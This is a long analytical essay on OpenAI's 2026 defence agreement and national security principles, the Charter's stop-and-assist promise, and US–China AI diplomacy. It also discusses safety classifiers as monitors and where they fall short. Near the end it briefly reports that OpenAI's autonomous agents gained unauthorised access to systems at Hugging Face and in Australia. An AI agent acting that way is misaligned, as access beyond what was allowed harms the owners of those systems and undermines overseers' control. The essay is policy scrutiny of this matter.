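OpenAI announced three "red lines" for its classified work: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring of citizens. It has published only a few paragraphs of the contract. These let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then set limits that prohibit less than the red lines do.

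| Restriction as announced | What the published clauses prohibit | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained" monitoring of US persons' private information and, since 2 March, intentional domestic surveillance | Information about Americans that a search collects by accident; surveillance of foreigners abroad |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Cases where none of these requires human control |
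| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities | Decisions that need no such approval |

The department writes its own policy, so it can change the second and third limits without asking OpenAI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, criticized this within days. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who described the wording around "all lawful use" as mostly "window dressing".

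OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published text does not achieve this. American courts normally read "lawful" as lawful at the time of the act. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), some savings banks had agreed with regulators to comply with applicable statutes, and the Supreme Court held that the clause obliged them to obey new laws. Companies that want to fix the law at a certain date use a "freezing clause", and OpenAI has not published one.

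Part of this argument goes too far. The court cases concern later laws that prohibited something a contract had allowed, whereas OpenAI worries that the government will permit itself more. A supplier can limit a customer to less than the law allows without restricting Congress. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes such restrictions as basic procurement law. OpenAI could have copied today's rules on human control into the contract as obligations, but the published clauses mostly just refer to them. The one dated reference, to a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, concerns testing before deployment and does not require a human to approve an attack.

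OpenAI and the department changed the surveillance terms on 2 March after public criticism. That day, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that agencies can legally buy huge amounts of personal data from brokers, and that analysing it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. The new wording closes this gap by prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

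The EFF, an American digital rights group, objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The US government has long maintained that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally, while monitoring foreigners. If an analyst asks a model to summarise a foreign suspect's contacts, and 200 of the 1,000 people in the summary are American, the analyst now has a file on each of them without having set out to monitor them. A clause on how the department must handle those 200 files would protect people better than one about the analyst's intentions.

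The surveillance clauses in the published terms protect US persons, broadly citizens and permanent residents. They don't protect Germans or South Koreans in their home countries, even though both governments have joined OpenAI for Countries. The exclusion of the intelligence agencies gives these people some protection for now, but a new agreement could end that exclusion.

### Controls that do not depend on the contract

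Even a perfect clause would be hard to enforce. Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, explains that a government contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. OpenAI's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the normal procurement rules and gives the supplier only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI has not said what type its 2026 agreement is. It says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, but by then the prohibited use would already have happened.

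OpenAI relies more on three technical and practical controls. The models run only in the cloud, so the military does not hold copies on its own devices. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that detect prohibited requests). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection, because it can stop a use before it happens.

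OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the cloud-only rule prevents. This is a good argument for a drone that must work while an enemy jams its signals, but a weaker one for a weapon with a reliable data link. It does not cover a model that chooses targets from a data centre. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Maven, a military system built by the data company Palantir.

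It is also unclear what would happen if OpenAI's classifiers blocked a lawful order. Altman told staff that he hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

This problem became more serious on 25 September 2026, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work it considered authorised, and that Anthropic's motives did not matter. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, so it has the same power that the judges treated as a risk. OpenAI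 can say that the Pentagon agreed to its controls, but the Pentagon could use the ruling against OpenAI if they fell out. A California judge has found a parallel designation of Anthropic unlawful, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal in Washington.

### How staff judged the agreement

Gizmodo reports that before the announcement, 96 OpenAI employees had signed a letter asking their leaders to keep refusing to let the department use the models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Afterwards, the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was "worth it".

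Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned over the Pentagon deal. She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Her complaint was mainly about the process. A CNN report carried by KQ2, a local television station, found the same view among other employees, many of whom accepted government work but thought this contract was rushed. Altman conceded that the deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

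### The National Security Principles

OpenAI issued a fuller policy in July, four months after the agreement. According to the company's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), David Kris, a national security expert, helped run the process and gave independent advice, and staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships took part. The principles apply to the existing agreement with the department and to new work.

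OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than authoritarian governments or a few private companies. It says democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves and to understand the technology well enough to govern it. But any government with powerful AI may use it to escape the checks on its power, so OpenAI wants to strengthen oversight as it supplies the tools.

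OpenAI concludes too much from the argument that governments need to understand AI. Legislators, auditors and courts need to study a model to regulate it, but they can do so without the army using it in combat, so military use has to be justified on grounds of defence.

OpenAI refuses to support four kinds of use:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** The ban also covers inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them, and fabricating evidence. "Domestic" means a government's surveillance of its own population or of others within its jurisdiction.
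- **High-stakes decisions without human judgment.** A system may not decide by itself that someone meets the legal standard for arrest, detention or surveillance, or deny them an essential service.
- **Force without human judgment.** OpenAI rules out systems that find, select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by people.
- **Evading the law or oversight.** This includes war crimes, genocide and other gross violations of human rights, and getting around elections, audits or required approvals.

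OpenAI's rules on the use of force depend on the phrase "appropriate human judgment". People must make informed decisions about the conditions in which a system operates, including the type of target, how long and over what area it may act, and the constraints on its use, but they do not have to approve every action. The standard is similar to that of OpenAI's customer, the Defense Department, whose 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

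Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to attack tanks in an empty stretch of desert, ten kilometres square, for two hours, and the drones choose which tanks to hit. OpenAI could support this because a person has set the kind of target, the area and the time. If the commander instead told the drones to attack "hostile fighters" in a city for a month, those limits would still exist, but nobody could make an informed judgment about whom the drones would kill. OpenAI should refuse to support that, but its rules set no maximum area or duration and leave the cases in between to its reviewers.

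OpenAI adds that human judgment must be more than a formality. It can become one when reviewers defer to the machine or lack the time to assess its output. If a model proposes 600 targets a day and three officers each work ten hours, they have three minutes per target. A human would be "in the loop" for every target but might not have time to find out that a warehouse is now a shelter. The principle gives OpenAI a reason to object to such a system even if the department's lawyers approve it.

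OpenAI's new principles do not rule out work on targeting, but systems that automate much of the process, or perform a critical part of it, need heightened scrutiny. Reviewers should consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. OpenAI also refuses to draw its line between offence and defence, since the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose. In the counter-drone project, for example, a system that finds the drone's operator can help troops take cover or attack. OpenAI's executives reassured employees about that project in 2024 by calling it defensive, but under the new principles that label no longer determines whether the work is acceptable.

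The "case law" method, in which past decisions guide later ones, suits a field where nobody can foresee every use. If OpenAI refused a tool that ranked suspects for arrest, for example, reviewers could compare the next policing request with that refusal. But precedent can also loosen a rule step by step, as each approval makes a slightly riskier one easier to justify. OpenAI also earns money if it approves a request, and the people a system might harm have no way to object, whereas a common-law judge has no stake in the result and hears both sides.

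### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| Subject | October 2024 statement | July 2026 principles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and weapons | No harming people, destroying property or developing weapons | No general ban on any of these; force requires appropriate human judgment | Loosened |
| Offensive operations and targeting | Not mentioned | Possible, with heightened scrutiny for targeting | Loosened |
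| Surveillance | No infringing basic rights | A defined ban on mass domestic surveillance | Clearer, but narrower |
| Decisions about individuals | No specific rule | No automatic decisions on arrest, detention or essential services | Clearer |
| War crimes and evading the law | No specific rule | Explicitly refused | Clearer |
| Oversight | Uses should be subject to oversight | No powerful system where no suitable body can oversee it | Tightened |
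| Review | Two named teams assess each use | A "set process" builds precedents; no teams named | Clearer on method, vaguer on who decides |

The largest change is to the first row. The 2026 principles allow an armed force to use the models to fight, which the 2024 ban prohibited, if people exercise enough judgment.

OpenAI told Amnesty International in May 2026 that its usage policies had long prohibited automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review, so the rule on decisions about individuals may not be stricter than before. Only the rule on oversight became clearly stricter, because OpenAI had earlier expressed a general hope for oversight and then made it a condition for supplying the system.

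The July principles are also looser than OpenAI's February announcement, which promised "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. OpenAI describes that restriction as consistent with the principles, and it is, in the sense that a contract can be stricter than the policy behind it. But the drones in the desert would break the February promise and still satisfy the July principles, so OpenAI could drop the promise from its next contract without changing its policy.

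### Cyber and biosecurity tools for allies

OpenAI published the principles while it was expanding its defensive work with allied governments. In the month before, it had set up Trusted Access for Cyber partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and South Korea, and with EU institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These partnerships are part of Daybreak, its cyber defence programme. OpenAI describes a separate, growing partnership with Britain on cybersecurity and on testing and evaluating AI. In June it also offered wider access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, to selected American and allied partners working on public health and biodefence.

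In both cybersecurity and biology, the same capability can be used to protect people or to harm them. A model that can find a flaw in a power company's software helps engineers fix it but also helps attackers exploit it, and knowledge of how a virus spreads can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI responds by deciding who may use the tool. This makes vetting users very important, but OpenAI has not published which agencies have access, what they can do with that access or how it checks them.

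The eight countries are all electoral democracies, so this part of OpenAI's work fits its talk of a democratic coalition better than its choice of first data-centre partner does. Cyber defence is also easier to justify than targeting, because it seldom involves killing anyone and because better defences make hospitals and power stations safer, whoever attacks them.

The Medicare breach shows a limit to the trust involved in OpenAI's cyber partnership with Australia. The breach happened in roughly the same month that OpenAI was arranging the partnership, but OpenAI did not yet know about it, so it could not have warned Australia during the talks.

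### Who should set the limits?

OpenAI's best argument for leaving most decisions to governments is that it is unelected. If a company could turn off a military system because it disliked an operation, it would have power over national defence without answering to voters. Armed forces are also subject to courts-martial, inspectors and legislative committees, which an AI company lacks. OpenAI says it supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses.

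Tillipman reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite position. She criticises OpenAI's contract because she thinks limits on surveillance and lethal force belong in public law, which legislators debate, everyone can read and every supplier must follow. The parties to a contract can change it in a weekend, as OpenAI and the department did with their surveillance terms.

It is hard to say what a company should do until the law is in place. "Any lawful use" lets the government benefit from every gap in the law, and Jain's example of purchased data shows that the gaps can be large. Hegseth's memo was also an instruction from one cabinet secretary, and Congress did not vote on it. A company that declines a category of work, as Anthropic did, overrides no democratic decision and leaves the government free to buy from someone else or pass a law. Secretly disabling a tool during an operation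 would be different, and openly agreed limits are the best way to avoid it.

OpenAI is right that legislatures should decide, but that is no reason to accept weaker limits until they do. It could support legislation and also write its February red lines into the contract in full.

### Checking what happens in secret

In February OpenAI said that its cloud system would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. In July it accepted that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". It may be able to verify compliance despite limited visibility, for example by letting classifiers record a type of violation without showing uncleared staff the content. But classifiers check requests and answers, and often can't check what happens afterwards. An officer's request for a list of everyone who visited an address looks the same whether the purpose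 is to trace a foreign agent or to watch a political meeting.

Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI about the company's human rights policies in military settings. In its reply of 12 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) argued that AI's use in conflict is "increasingly unavoidable", so the relevant question is how to reduce the harm and uphold human rights. It described its rules for ordinary users, repeated the three red lines, and said its agreement with the department included them. It also pointed to limits on deployment, technical guardrails and embedded staff. It said it would "work with the Department to remediate" any violation it found.

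The reply does not resolve the main difficulties. Armies will use some AI whatever OpenAI does, but that does not show that OpenAI should supply it or which tasks it should supply it for. The published clauses are narrower than the red lines that OpenAI told Amnesty were in the agreement, so either the unpublished text is stronger or the letter overstates the protection. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the relevant terms. The promise to remediate sets no deadline or penalty and gives outsiders no role. The people most likely to suffer from a targeting mistake live abroad and would probably never learn that a model had contributed to it.

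Official overseers can legally examine what OpenAI and Amnesty cannot, but they are slow. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (18 August 2026) that small teams with "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that work at machine speed. It proposes three principles: AI should support human and institutional judgment without replacing it, authorised reviewers should be able to trace how AI contributed to a decision, and oversight bodies should use AI themselves.

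Over the following year, OpenAI plans to give such bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It will also help them test tools that examine the records behind a decision, such as the model's inputs and outputs and the other programs it used. The bodies will keep control of the evidence and findings. An inspector could use the records to check all 600 targets proposed in a day for signs that officers had approved them too quickly, then read the suspicious cases in full.

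The sum is 2.5% of the ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 defence contract, and some of it will come as credits that introduce new customers to OpenAI's products. The larger risk is that inspectors will use one OpenAI model to check the work of another. If both models mistake a certain kind of vehicle for a missile launcher, the check will not catch the error. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible". Inspectors should insist on being able to use those models, and should have a budget for this that does not come from the company whose system is under review.

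## How the strategy compares with the 2018 Charter

OpenAI was still a nonprofit research laboratory when it first published its Charter, in April 2018 according to Willison (2026). The text fits on a page and mentions no country, army or form of government. Comparing it with the coalition strategy therefore means applying its promises to choices it does not cover.

### Benefits for everyone and limits on power

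In the Charter, OpenAI first promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all". It also says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that benefit. Several parts of the country programme fit this promise well. Estonian teenagers and Maltese citizens get a service that many of them would not have paid for, and anyone can download the open-weight models, including people outside the coalition.

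The Charter conflicts most clearly with the three-tier export plan that OpenAI proposed in March 2025. OpenAI wanted to keep strict controls on the advanced chips that China, with about a sixth of the world's people, could buy. Whether that breaks the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity depends on what "benefit" means, which the Charter leaves open. If researchers in Texas use AI to find a cancer drug and sell it everywhere, people in China benefit without using the model. But if benefiting from AGI means being able to use it, the plan deliberately benefits some people less than others.

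OpenAI also promises to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The word "enabling" makes it answerable for its customers' conduct as well as its own. Its red lines on persecution and mass surveillance fit this promise, and its 2025 definition of democratic AI, which included preventing governments from using AI to amass control, nearly restates it. Stargate UAE is harder to defend under this promise because the Emirati national security adviser controls the company that builds the site, and so is the plan to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America, which deliberately concentrates capability in one country.

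The Charter, however, promises only to avoid "undue" concentration of power. A supporter of the coalition can argue that power held by elected governments, and checked by courts and a free press, is less dangerous than the same power held by the Chinese government. Altman argued roughly this in 2024, and it is compatible with the Charter. But the argument does not apply to the UAE, whose rulers are unelected.

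The Charter's phrase "harm humanity" is even looser. Few people would say that a drone strike that kills ten people harms humanity, so the Charter limits OpenAI's military work much less than the company's 2024 ban on harming people did.

### A duty to humanity

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put someone else's interests ahead of its own. Altman had made a similar point a year earlier, in a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*: "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole."

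Delaware's attorney general enforces this duty. Under state law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect her, so a Kenyan who thinks that OpenAI has favoured Americans can write to her but can't vote in her election.

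The coalition strategy is consistent with the Charter's duty to humanity if American leadership is best for people everywhere, including those in the countries that fall behind. OpenAI has mostly asserted this rather than argued for it. OpenAI opens its 2025 security paper with its mission to benefit all of humanity, then moves straight to keeping the best infrastructure in America. It connects the two only by stating its belief that working closely with the US government "best advances democratic AI".

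OpenAI also promised in 2018 to minimise conflicts of interest among "employees and stakeholders" that could compromise broad benefit. Its several ties to the UAE create a new conflict of this kind. OpenAI could reply that the clause does not mention governments and that its drafters probably had investors in mind, but the UAE's state funds are investors too.

The Foundation's directors would have to notice such conflicts, but most have a conflict of their own because they also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the restructuring after one year, counts only two of the 11 who do not. The second, Paul Christiano, has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California.

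### Leadership and cooperation

The Charter's clause on technical leadership is the easiest to reconcile with the strategy. OpenAI wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Staying at the cutting edge requires enormous computing power, and Stargate is a way to get it.

In the Charter, leadership is a means of influencing how AGI affects society, whereas the security paper makes "our technology leadership" the first of three guiding principles, and "our" seems to cover both OpenAI and the United States. The Charter also sets a lower bar, since three or four developers can be on the cutting edge at once, and it doesn't require one country to be ahead of another. OpenAI never specified how much leadership is enough, so it can cite the Charter's leadership clause to support almost any investment.

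The last clause commits OpenAI to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions" and to seek "a global community working together". Its research with the University of Tartu and its cybersecurity partnerships with eight allied governments fit that commitment. A coalition defined by its opposition to China is hard to call a global community, though it could become one if OpenAI meant to admit others later. The clause sets no timetable and does not require OpenAI to work with every government.

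In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expected to publish less of its research as the risks grew, and expected sharing its work on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Keeping its models secret is therefore consistent with the Charter. Sharing the lessons of its national security reviews only with its own staff is harder to reconcile with the Charter, because those lessons are close to the policy work it planned to share.

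### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". So it promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

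OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the clause as "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". Under that description, OpenAI might only have to help with safety and could keep its models and chips to itself.

OpenAI presumably decides for itself whether the conditions hold, although it has the most to lose if they do. The clause also depends on who is ahead. Suppose OpenAI puts a rival's chance of building AGI within two years at 55% and its own at 70%. The rival has passed the suggested threshold, but OpenAI is still closer to AGI, so the promise does not apply. Both companies can keep racing in the same conditions that worried OpenAI in 2018. If the rival's chance rose to 80%, OpenAI would have to stop competing. OpenAI can avoid having to keep the promise by staying ahead, as the coalition strategy aims to do.

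Anthropic would be the simplest test of the promise, because no export law prevents one American company from helping another. Its founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, and it has since grown past OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Commercial success is weak evidence about who will reach AGI first, however. OpenAI does not appear to have published any estimate of how close its rivals are to AGI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise is about to apply.

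### A Chinese laboratory close to AGI

Suppose that a laboratory in Shanghai has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 40% chance. The laboratory publishes its safety tests, has twice delayed a release because a model failed them, and admits foreign inspectors. It is clearly safety-conscious and ahead of OpenAI, and the clause has no condition about nationality.

The difficult condition is "value-aligned", which the Charter does not define. If it means sharing the Charter's aims, a Chinese laboratory could qualify by committing to spread benefits broadly and oppose concentrated power, but it could hardly qualify if the term means democratic values in the sense OpenAI used in 2025. The first meaning fits the text better, since the Charter never mentions democracy.

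OpenAI's strongest objection would be that the laboratory's own values might not matter. OpenAI argued in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models or hand over data. A laboratory cannot credibly promise to share AGI with the world if the state can take AGI from it. The US government also puts pressure on American developers, including Anthropic, but Anthropic could sue and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company would probably have less protection. The laboratory might therefore qualify only if the agreement also bound the Chinese government.

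If it did qualify, the two halves of the promise would raise different problems. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing, because no export rule forces it to keep training models. Stopping would anger investors and partner governments, but on safety and security issues OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. The promise appears under the heading "Long-term safety", so the board would have good grounds for treating it as a safety issue.

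Assisting the laboratory would be much harder.

| Form of help | US export controls | OpenAI's coalition commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Generally allowed, since the rules exempt published information | Compatible |
| Private technical advice | May need a licence, depending on the technology | Would need Washington's support in practice |
| Model weights | The specific control ended in November 2026; rules on forbidden users and uses remain | Contrary to the aim of keeping the lead |
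| Advanced chips, or large amounts of computing power abroad | Licence needed | Contrary to the aim of keeping the lead |

Washington might license older chips for sale to China, but probably not in time. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The Charter's suggested trigger is a good chance of AGI within two years.

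OpenAI could therefore stop competing and publish its safety work. Most other help would need permission from the US government, which wants to stay ahead of China. OpenAI would have the best chance of getting it under an agreement between the two governments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. If they do, OpenAI's engineers might be able to help a Chinese laboratory test its model without giving it the means to build a better one.

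### Altman's principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 Altman published "Our principles", a statement with five headings. Under "democratization", OpenAI says it will resist the concentration of power and wants democratic processes to shape the key decisions about AI. "Empowerment" means giving users wide freedom while limiting harm, and "universal prosperity" means a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. Under "resilience", OpenAI says it will help society defend itself against dangers such as engineered pathogens. Under "adaptability", it warns that it will change its positions as it learns, and may have to trade some empowerment for more resilience.

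Altman cites universal prosperity to justify building data centres around the world, which he says would help make AI cheap enough for everyone. He expects people with easy access to powerful AI to find new ways to create value and make scientific discoveries, but adds that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can participate. That seems right, because cheap AI could still leave most of the profit with the companies that use it best.

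The argument supports building wherever power and land are cheap. It doesn't justify reserving the most advanced sites for the United States or asking a foreign partner to help pay for American ones. OpenAI still needs its 2025 argument about security and technological leadership to support those parts of the strategy.

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the statement with the Charter and found no mention of stepping aside for another project. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further".

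Altman's statement goes further than the Charter in one respect, because a serious unsolved problem can be a reason to stop competing regardless of who is ahead, including when OpenAI has a 70% chance of reaching AGI and its rival has 55%. But it is a much weaker promise. Altman expects to collaborate but does not commit OpenAI to stop competing, and he neither sets a threshold nor explains who would decide that a problem was solved.

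Altman also promised in the statement to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". By that standard he should have explained why the stop-and-assist promise was missing, but he did not. Perhaps he saw no change to explain because the Charter remained in force.

His blog suggests another reason. Earlier that month, Desmarais reports, he had written there that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Stop-and-assist is a rule for a race that one project wins, and it matters less who finishes first if everyone is going to share the technology. But heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) points out that OpenAI has itself become one of the industry's most powerful companies, so it would be giving people access to the technology while keeping control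 of it.

### Does the Charter still stand?

The Charter formally remains in force. OpenAI still had the full text on its website in late June 2026, two months after Altman's statement, with the stop-and-assist promise intact. OpenAI had also agreed to keep the Charter as part of its restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) commits the new company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, so Altman could not have repealed the Charter just by publishing a statement.

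Delaware required the company to use the Charter's principles as a condition of not objecting to the restructuring. A lawyer in the attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

The Charter's legal force is weaker than this suggests. The for-profit subsidiary's old operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. The new company's certificate of incorporation contains the mission but not the stop-and-assist promise. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally. The attorneys general could still try to enforce their agreements, but a member of the public who thought OpenAI had broken the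 promise would probably have to persuade one of them to act.

OpenAI might also be able to edit the Charter itself. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, including changes to the company's mission, but the OpenAI Charter is not on the list. (The "Delaware charter" on that list is the certificate of incorporation.) The memorandum identifies the OpenAI Charter by its web address and does not specify whether OpenAI may change the page. Delaware requires notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which may or may not include rewriting a Charter principle.

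Editing the Charter would be consistent with OpenAI's past behavior. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The Charter still commits OpenAI to building "safe and beneficial AGI", which regulators can cite.

OpenAI seems to rely on the newer document in its daily work. It wrote in its June 2026 public policy agenda that five core principles guide its work, and linked to Altman's statement. It has not said which document takes priority if they conflict, for example if a safety-conscious rival pulled ahead and OpenAI wanted to keep competing.

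### Pacing, the United Nations and talks with China

In March 2025, Lehane sent the White House a plan that put China in the bottom tier. OpenAI began to argue for cooperation with China in 2026. That May, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a US-led global AI body that China might join, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* He compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested building it by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes.

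In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. A slowdown would address the Charter's original worry more directly than anything in the country programme, because it would give everyone more time for safety work. OpenAI would also have to give up less than under its stop-and-assist promise, which would require it to stop while another project went ahead.

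Altman argued for international cooperation at the UN Security Council on 23 September, saying that there are times when competing countries "still come together for shared interests" and that this must be one of them, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He also warned that anyone who claims to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", as Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) reports. He may have been thinking of a rival company, but the warning applies equally well to a coalition whose members trust only one another with the technology.

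The United States and China had already held their first high-level discussion of AI's dangers in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

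The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Afterwards Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That could mean anything from approving each strike to setting general limits in advance, much like the "appropriate human judgment" in OpenAI's principles.

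The incident channel depends on companies like OpenAI to report serious incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the other country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face and in Australia. Each government would first need a domestic rule requiring companies to report such incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for warnings. Australia heard about the Medicare breach twelve weeks after it happened. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese hospital and the warning took as long, Beijing might already have concluded that the attack was deliberate.

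### A third option after all?

Altman's 2024 statement that there was "no third option" was about who would lead. He did not rule out cooperation on safety, and even suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but he assumed that the right side had to win first. His 2026 request that competing powers cooperate while still competing is a third option.

Cooperation between the US and China on AI has so far been mostly talk. The two governments have agreed to warn each other of accidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they have not announced any limit on the pace of AI development or any inspections to verify one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US announced new restrictions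 on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. During the Shenzhen visit, Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

OpenAI now supports this option alongside its coalition, though the two are in tension. Export controls were the main Chinese grievance in Switzerland, and OpenAI's 2025 plan would have kept the strictest of them. China may have a reason to negotiate only if the United States is ahead, as OpenAI could argue, but the controls also give Beijing a reason to suspect that talk of safety is a way of holding it back. OpenAI would be more persuasive if it announced which inspections of its own data centres it would accept as part of a joint slowdown, since neither government could trust the other's promise to slow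 down without a way to check it.

### Three readings of the strategy

Most of OpenAI's decisions fit three accounts of its motives, because a data centre in a friendly country can serve humanity, the alliance and the company's revenue at once. The most useful evidence comes from decisions where those aims would lead to different choices.

By OpenAI's own account, it is carrying out the Charter in a divided world. On this view, a coalition of willing countries is the closest thing to a global community that can be built while China and the United States are rivals, and the Charter requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge. The open-weight release supports this reading because it gave people everywhere a free model that OpenAI cannot take back. Altman's appeal to rival countries at the United Nations also supports it.

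The security paper is harder to explain this way. To show that the Charter requires the best infrastructure to stay in America, OpenAI would have to show that people elsewhere are better off as a result. It is also hard to explain this way why the UAE became the first partner, since no known condition protected the country's critics.

One possible criticism is that OpenAI has replaced the Charter's commitment to humanity with a commitment to an alliance. No single critic seems to have made this case in full, but several have made parts of it. Marietje Schaake argued that the US government had most to gain from OpenAI for Countries. The boycott campaign QuitGPT attacks the company's closeness to American politics, according to heise online. At the Security Council, Bengio objected that companies choose to race, which undermines the claim that the alliance is necessary.

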